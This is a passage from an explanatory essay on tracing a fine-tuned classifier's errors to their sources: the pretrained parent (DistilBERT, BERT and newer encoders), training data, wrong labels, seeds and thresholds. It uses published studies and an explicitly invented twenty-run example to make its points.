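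The measure of bias was roughly the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation. It averaged 0.42 with the imbalanced data and 0.13 with the balanced data. Swapping BERT for DistilBERT made little difference for most occupations, and DistilBERT was as fair or fairer for the most imbalanced ones, so the data mattered much more than the choice between these two parents. But DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, and a less closely related parent could still have a larger effect.

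The benefit of balancing seems to conflict with Steed and colleagues' study, in which balancing hardly changed the pattern of bias across occupations. Both results could be right, because the pattern can stay the same while all the gaps shrink. But Baksi and colleagues also found little benefit from rebalancing, so the disagreement may be partly real.

### Error analyses on small datasets

Many people encounter DistilBERT in applied studies with small datasets. These studies often end by listing errors and guessing at the cause, but the reported experiments can seldom test those guesses.

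In *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION*, Emon (2025) trained classifiers to say how two pieces of a cricket report relate, for example whether the second contrasts with the first or gives its cause. The data came from ten reports with 57 units of text. Emon repeated examples of the rarer relations until each of the eight relations had 25, for a total of 200. On the test set, DistilBERT scored 90% and BERT 80%. Simple classifiers trained on the frozen encoders' vectors scored 90% with DistilBERT and 97% with BERT.

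DistilBERT often labelled causes as mere additions, and Emon suggests that a compressed model may lack some of BERT's deeper understanding of context. That explanation fits poorly with BERT's lower score. The scores also probably don't measure performance on new texts. The validation results include 22.5%, 27.5% and 85%, which suggests a validation set of 40 examples. Taking 40 of the 57 originals would leave only 17 for training, so the examples were probably copied before the split. Copies of the same example could then be in both the training set and the test set.

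The networks had also not finished training. An untrained classifier with eight labels has a loss of about 2.08, and DistilBERT's training loss was still 1.36 when training stopped. A simple classifier using BERT's frozen vectors got 97% right, so the parent's vectors contained the information needed for this test set, despite whatever went wrong in fine-tuning.

A pretrained parent can also be poorly suited to the input. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) reports a test on 3,300 Slovenian sentences, with 80% used for training. The classifier received each sentence as a string of words with codes for their grammatical roles. A multilingual DistilBERT, with its weights frozen and small LoRA matrices added, scored 0.47, then 0.57 after improvements to the training. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored 0.95.

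The paper attributes the errors to the coded strings looking nothing like the text DistilBERT learned from. This is plausible, and it would mean that the parent and the data format together caused the errors. The paper also proposes suitable tests: using the plain sentences and fine-tuning all the weights of a model for Slovenian or related languages. Without those runs, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the format and how much from freezing the parent. The improvement from 0.47 to 0.57, at least, did not come from the parent's pretraining, because the parent and the sentences stayed the same.

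*RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) came closer to locating the source of an error. It describes a team in a competition on rating tutors that fine-tuned DistilBERT on a few thousand tutor responses to judge questions such as whether a response identified the pupil's mistake. The classifier could answer "Yes", "To some extent" or "No", but it never chose "To some extent".

After the first DistilBERT classifier failed to separate the three groups of responses, the team merged "To some extent" with "No" and trained a classifier with two labels. Its score for "Yes" was lower for the "No" responses than for the "To some extent" responses, although training had treated them as the same. The team could therefore separate all three groups with two thresholds. Because both classifiers had the same parent, the parent's vectors evidently contained some information about the distinction, and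 the original failure came at least partly from how the first classifier learned to use its labels.

### Newer compact encoders

DistilBERT dates from 2019, and newer parents of similar size are considerably better. ModernBERT is a redesigned BERT trained on trillions of tokens, and Ettin is a family of encoders of many sizes, all trained on the same data. Shtopko and colleagues trained EdgeCoder-31M on about a trillion tokens with their own method, ModernELECTRA. In this method, another network replaces some of the words in a text and the encoder learns to detect which ones, while an extra task makes it also keep track of the neighbouring words.

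| Parent | Parameters | RTE | MRPC | Film reviews | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 66.1 | 86.8 | 92.2 | 81.5 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 78.2 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 84.7 |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 31 million | 82.7 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 86.0 |
| Ettin-68m | 68 million | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 87.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | 87.4 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 88.4 |

The differences are largest on RTE, where DistilBERT was weakest. But these scores are favourable, because the standard procedure is to try up to 40 combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on the test questions. With only 277 questions, that selection alone could add a few points. Shtopko and colleagues also trained EdgeCoder-31M on the 393,000 examples of MNLI before fine-tuning it on RTE and MRPC, so its RTE score of 82.7 is not what a parent fresh from pretraining would reach with 2,490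 examples.

Ettin-68m is the most useful comparison because it is almost the same size as DistilBERT. Their scores imply that DistilBERT gets about 94 of the 277 RTE questions wrong and Ettin about 45, so Ettin correctly answers at least 49 of the questions DistilBERT misses. On the 872 film-review sentences, this time after fine-tuning on 67,000 examples, Ettin correctly classifies at least 19 of the 68 that DistilBERT gets wrong.

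## How can one tell where a classifier's errors come from?

Replacing DistilBERT with Ettin would correct many of its errors on RTE, but this doesn't prove that DistilBERT caused them. A few thousand more training examples might have corrected the same errors. To tell where an error comes from, one has to change each possible cause separately and see which changes remove the error.

### Why refinement does not imply blame

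The argument from size does not show that the classifier's errors must originate in the parent, even if fine-tuning only refines what the parent already stores.

Suppose a frozen encoder scores reviews from 0 to 10 and ranks them perfectly from worst to best. The client wants everything above 6 to count as positive, so fine-tuning only has to learn the cut-off. The training set has two negative reviews, scored 1 and 2, and two positive ones, scored 7 and 9. Any cut-off between 2 and 7 fits them. If the training method picks the midpoint, 4.5, the classifier will wrongly call every review between 4.5 and 6 positive.

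The parent's ranking is correct, and fine-tuning only chose a cut-off on it. The errors come from a gap in the training set. One more negative review at 5.5 would have moved the cut-off to 6.25 and removed nearly all of them. A wrong label can do similar damage. If an annotator had marked the review at 7 as negative, the cut-off would have moved to 8, and the classifier would have rejected good reviews between 6 and 8.

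Real fine-tuning can go wrong in more ways, because the classification head is not pretrained and a small sample can contain an accidental shortcut. The conclusion may still be true of a particular classifier, but it needs evidence from that classifier.

### Errors of commission and omission

A pretrained parent can contribute to a classifier's errors in two ways. It can pass on a misleading association, such as one between Afghanistan and bad news (an error of commission). It can also lack a distinction that the task needs and the training set is too small to teach, such as the one between sincere and sarcastic praise (an error of omission).

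Both kinds of error count as inherited under the swap test, because a better parent would prevent them and another equally small training set would not. Training the same network from random weights can distinguish them. That network never learned the association with Afghanistan, so it may classify that review correctly. It also can't recognize sarcasm, so it will probably misclassify the sarcastic review.

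It seems fair to attribute errors of commission to the parent. Errors of omission are due as much to the dataset, since enough labelled examples of sarcasm would also have prevented them. If a probe trained on several thousand examples can detect sarcasm in the parent's frozen vectors, the parent already represents the distinction, and the 1,000 reviews were too few to make the classifier use it.

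A parent that is better overall can also introduce errors. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT in five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each parent five times. On MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples, the largest size was 10 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, but it did worse on at least 4% of the questions after the researchers allowed for chance. Some of these errors may be errors of commission, but the researchers could not find a pattern in them.

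### Seven possible sources

The parent is only one of the things that can cause an error.

| Source | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Careful readers agree with the classifier | Relabel the reviews without showing its answers |
| Wrong training labels | Similar training reviews have conflicting labels | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Missing cases | Errors cluster in a kind of review that is rare in the training set | Add examples and plot accuracy against training set size |
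| The parent's features | The same errors occur with different training samples | Swap the parent, and compare a frozen encoder with a fully tuned one |
| The tokenizer | Texts with different meanings produce the same tokens | Compare the tokens, then try a parent with another tokenizer |
| Chance | The error comes and goes between seeds | Repeat the run with several seeds |
| The decision threshold | Most errors go in one direction and have scores near the cut-off | Choose a new cut-off on separate labelled reviews |

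A learning curve plots accuracy against training set size. An overall curve can hide errors caused by cases missing from the training set. If 1% of reviews are polite complaints, learning to classify all of them correctly raises overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The curve may look flat while the classifier improves greatly on these reviews, so they need a separate curve.

Freezing the encoder is also an imperfect test. If an error disappears when the whole encoder is fine-tuned, the training data evidently contained enough information to correct it. But an error that appears only with a frozen encoder doesn't necessarily come from the parent. In the hate speech experiments by Jin and colleagues, for example, freezing the encoder made the classifier rely more on crude cues.

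Changing the threshold for "positive" is the easiest remedy because it requires no training. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 causes the classifier to label more good reviews positive, but also some bad ones. This can correct a classifier that labels too few reviews positive, but not one that ranks a bad review above a good one.

### Wrong labels

It makes sense to check the test labels first, because a wrong label can make a correct prediction look like an error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. They flagged examples where a model that had not trained on the example confidently predicted a different label. Five people then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer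 than three of the five chose it.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. The true figure could be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the model had not flagged. The model flagged 1,310 of IMDb's 25,000 test reviews, and the judges rejected the labels of 725, or 2.9% of all the test reviews. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and no answer had a majority for the other 552. So about 0.7% of the labels were clearly wrong and 2.2% were disputable.

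At these rates, a test set of 2,000 reviews would contain about 58 doubtful labels, 14 of them clearly wrong. Correcting all 58 would still leave at least 182 errors for a classifier with 240 apparent errors. If a classifier had 60 apparent errors, doubtful labels could account for nearly all of them.

As a model improves, faults in the test can account for a larger share of its apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 250 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on at every attempt. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 143 cases. In another 95, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because the model wrote P/(3√6) where the reference had √6P/18. The model was wrong in the remaining 12. *Stands to Reason* (2025) reports a milder version of the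 same effect in idiom detection, where many of the larger models' supposed errors were on examples with incorrect or ambiguous labels.

However, relabelling only the apparent errors can make the classifier look more accurate than it is, because it can turn errors into correct answers but can't reveal reviews where the label and the classifier are both wrong. This happens when annotators make the same systematic mistake in the training and test sets. Northcutt and colleagues found that large image classifiers reproduced wrong test labels more often than small ones did, and scored worse than the small ones once people had corrected those labels.

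A fair check for wrong labels includes reviews that the classifier seemed to get right. Zhong and colleagues ran such a check on examples that their smallest BERT almost always got right and their largest almost always got wrong. The first author judged 100 examples per task, some of these suspicious ones and some ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. On film reviews, 10% of the suspicious examples had wrong labels and another 25% were too unclear to judge, compared with 0% and 6% of the ordinary examples. Most of the suspicious examples were labeled correctly, so wrong labels explained only part of the largest model's failures.

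To check for wrong training labels, one can flag suspicious examples in the same way, have people review them, and retrain. Swapping one training sample for another may not help if both come from the same source. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how mistakes in older benchmarks reappear in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many variants, because people assume the original labels are correct.

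### Tracing an error to training examples

If a particular training review causes an error, removing it and retraining should correct the error, but a single such comparison provides almost no evidence. Jordan discusses evidence from image classifiers that changing one bit of the starting weights can alter the final predictions as much as changing the seed, although the effect depends on how long the model trains. Removing a review also disturbs the run, so a prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the review's content.

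A better method averages over many runs. Jordan mentions several groups who have trained large numbers of networks on randomly varied data. For the review classifier, one could fine-tune 400 times, each time on a random half of the 1,000 reviews. Each review would then be present in about 200 runs and absent from about 200. Its estimated influence on a given test error is

influence = (error rate in runs with the review) − (error rate in runs without it).

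If the error occurs in about half of all runs, the standard error of this difference is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points. An influence of less than 10 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. Since there are 1,000 reviews to compare, about 50 will appear to have an influence of 10 points or more by chance alone. The next step is to remove the most suspicious reviews as a group and retrain with several seeds.

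Confirming that certain training reviews influenced an error does not rule out the parent as a contributing cause. A handful of unfavourable reviews about Afghanistan might mislead a classifier built from one parent but not one built from another. The method also does not work for errors caused by cases missing from the training set, because no training review is responsible for them.

### How many errors do classifiers share?

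If errors mostly came from the parent, two classifiers with the same parent should make mostly the same errors, and classifiers with different parents should differ more. Sellam and colleagues measured how often pairs of their fine-tuned classifiers agreed. The table gives six of their results as rates of disagreement. The parents are their 25 copies of BERT, and the two classifiers in a pair always have different fine-tuning seeds.

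| Task | Training examples | Disagreement, same parent | Disagreement, different parents | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 2,490 | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,668 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 16% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,551 | 8.5% | 10.3% | 21% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,349 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 52% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 363,846 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 392,702 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 55% |

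On the three small training sets, swapping one copy of BERT for another adds little to the disagreement that changing the fine-tuning seed already causes. It adds more on two of the three large sets. One would expect the opposite if small training sets simply made classifiers more dependent on their parents. The tasks differ in other ways too, but chance in fine-tuning seems to have a large effect on individual errors when data are scarce.

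Most errors are nevertheless shared. On a task with two labels, two classifiers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate e and they disagree on a share d of the questions, they are both wrong on

e − d/2.

Sellam and colleagues report an average RTE accuracy of 65.5% for five of the parents, so the error rate e is 34.5%. Two runs with the same parent are then both wrong on about 21.7% of the questions, and two runs with different parents on about 21.0%. A run therefore shares roughly 63% of its errors with another run from the same parent and 61% with a run from a different parent. If errors were independent, it would share only 34.5%. Most of the shared errors must come from something that all the runs have in common, such as the architecture, the pretraining text, the 2,490 examples or the test questions.

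Zhong and colleagues reached a similar result on MNLI by splitting the error rate into three parts. Suppose classifiers built from one parent get a question wrong 80% of the time, and those built from another parent 20% of the time. The average error rate is 0.5, and it divides as follows:

- The part common to all runs is the square of the average, 0.5² = 0.25.
- The part due to the parent's seed is the variance between 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.09.
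- The part due to the fine-tuning seed is the average variance within a parent, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

For BERT-Base, the three parts averaged 0.134, 0.010 and 0.043 over all questions, or 72%, 5% and 23% of the total error. The 5% measures only the difference between pretraining seeds. The 72% includes the effects of the pretraining text, the MNLI examples and any wrong labels.

Large text-generating models from different companies also share many errors, even when nobody has fine-tuned them for the test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. For classifiers with two labels this figure is always 100%, so one has to count how often both models err on the same example.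 In a larger comparison of 349 models, agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models regardless of developer.

Models may share mistakes because they learned them from overlapping web text, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern. If 3% of the keys are wrong and the models know the right answers to those questions, the bad keys account for a tenth of the apparent errors of a model with a 30% error rate, and half of those of a model with a 6% error rate. Two accurate models would then often be marked wrong on the same questions even though both had answered correctly.

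Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found signs that some errors come from faulty official answers. Of 3,076 medical exam questions, all 12 models missed 107, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. One question asks whether a common disability score is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. Every model answered "no", but the official answer is "yes". A newer model judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed.

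Nananukul and Kejriwal had no doctors review these questions, and they point out that models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake. The newer model could share it as well. They therefore recommend the questions for review rather than calling them errors. *LR-Robot* (2026) reports that five models misclassified largely the same research abstracts and attributes this to ambiguity in the abstracts. That is a reasonable guess, but the pattern of errors alone doesn't favor it over a shared fault in the models.

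Majority voting also does not remove errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on each of 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Choosing a second parent from another developer may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the rate at which two models are both wrong as

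p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They used probes to read judgements about true and false claims from 15 open models. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Two review classifiers with error rates of 12% would share about 105 errors in 2,000 reviews at the higher correlation and 84 at the lower one. With no correlation, they would share 29.

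In the actual data, two models from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families had the higher rate. Models varied so much in accuracy that their family hardly mattered.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. For reviews, one could use "This is worth seeing" and "This is not worth seeing". The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

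### An invented example with twenty runs

This example uses invented figures and applies the cross-tuning design of Itzhak and colleagues to individual reviews. Two parents, A and B, are fine-tuned separately on each of two independent samples of 1,000 labelled reviews, with five seeds per combination. The resulting 20 classifiers all label the same 2,000 test reviews. One classifier, from parent A and sample 1, makes 240 errors.

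| Where the error occurs | Number of errors | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| In all 20 runs | 70 | Something common to all the runs |
| In all ten runs with parent A and none with parent B | 60 | Parent A |
| In all ten runs on sample 1 and none on sample 2 | 40 | Sample 1 |
| No such pattern | 70 | Chance, joint causes or weaker effects |

The 60 errors that follow parent A, a quarter of the total, are inherited by the swap test's definition. They could come from A's pretraining text, architecture, tokenizer or pretraining seed. The fine-tuning data may still have contributed, as with the polite complaints, and 50 labelled examples of the right kind might be enough to correct A.

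The 40 errors that appear only after training on sample 1 occur with both parents, which suggests a problem in that sample, such as wrong labels, an accidental shortcut or the lack of a kind of review that sample 2 includes. Relabelling sample 1 and retraining on random halves of it could show which problem is responsible.

The 70 errors without a pattern can't all be attributed to chance. Suppose each run with parent A has a 90% probability of getting a certain review wrong, and runs with parent B always get it right. If the chosen run gets it wrong, the probability that the other nine runs with parent A do too is 0.9⁹, or 39%. So 61% of such errors end up in the last row, although parent A is responsible for them. An error that occurs in all five runs with parent A and sample 1, and nowhere else, would also be in that row, although its cause is the combination of that parent and that sample.

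The number of runs affects the size of every group of errors. *EpiLens* (2026) makes this point about papers that a model misclassified at least once in five runs, since each extra run gives a paper another chance to join the list. Errors that are counted only if they occur in every run become rarer with more runs. The error rate for each combination of parent and sample is therefore a better measure than all-or-nothing patterns.

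Repeating runs with different seeds protects against false patterns. Suppose each run independently has a 50% chance of misclassifying a review. If the chosen run gets it wrong, the probability that the error follows parent A exactly across the other 19 runs is 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. With a single seed per combination, there would be only three other runs, and the probability would be 0.5³, or one in eight. Many chance errors in a four-run experiment would therefore look as if they came from the parent.

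### The errors that every run makes

The 70 universal errors are the hardest to interpret. The reviews could be mislabeled or too ambiguous for anyone to classify. Both training samples could lack the same kind of review. Both parents could also have learned the same misleading association, which is quite possible if they share a pretraining corpus, as BERT and DistilBERT do.

Relabelling separates bad labels and ambiguous reviews from real errors. Five readers could judge the 70 reviews that every classifier got wrong, mixed with 70 that the classifiers got right, and mark each "positive", "negative" or "unclear". If they agreed with the classifiers on 20 of the first 70 and marked another 15 of them "unclear", 35 real errors would remain.

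Testing for a flaw in the pretraining text that A and B share requires a third parent with the same architecture and tokenizer but different pretraining text. If classifiers built from this parent reliably get a review right that those built from A and B get wrong, the shared text is the likely source of the error. Networks trained from random starting weights can then help show whether the shared text introduced the error or only lacked what was needed to prevent it. If they also get the review right with every seed, pretraining on the shared text probably introduced the error.

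To test for a gap in the data, one can add a few hundred labelled reviews of the same kinds as the 35 and fine-tune A and B again. Both tests should be run on all 35 errors. Suppose the third parent corrects 10 and the extra reviews correct 20, with 5 errors in both groups. Someone who ran only one test would blame those 5 on pretraining or on the data, depending on the test, when either remedy corrects them. The 10 errors that neither test corrects may be hard for this architecture, or may need more examples than were added.

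### What a smaller experiment would miss

Someone who trains one classifier from one parent, on one sample, with one seed sees only a list of 240 errors. They can relabel the reviews, compare tokens and adjust the threshold, but they can't tell which errors would change with a different parent, sample or seed. The same invented figures show that partial repeats can be misleading.

| What the experiment varies | Errors that occur in every run | Sources it cannot separate |
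|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | At least 170 | Parent, sample and common causes |
| Seeds and samples | At least 130 | Parent and common causes |
| Seeds and parents | At least 110 | Sample and common causes |
| Seeds, samples and parents | 70 | Common causes |

Testing only one parent is not enough to show which errors come from it. For example, at least 130 errors persist across both samples with parent A, but 70 of these also occur with parent B, and at least 20 of those 70 are not actually errors.

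The full experiment takes little compute. Its 20 runs of 96 updates total 1,920 updates, fewer than a single pass through the 67,000 film-review examples of SST-2 would take. Most of the work is for people, who have to label a second sample of 1,000 reviews and check the test labels.
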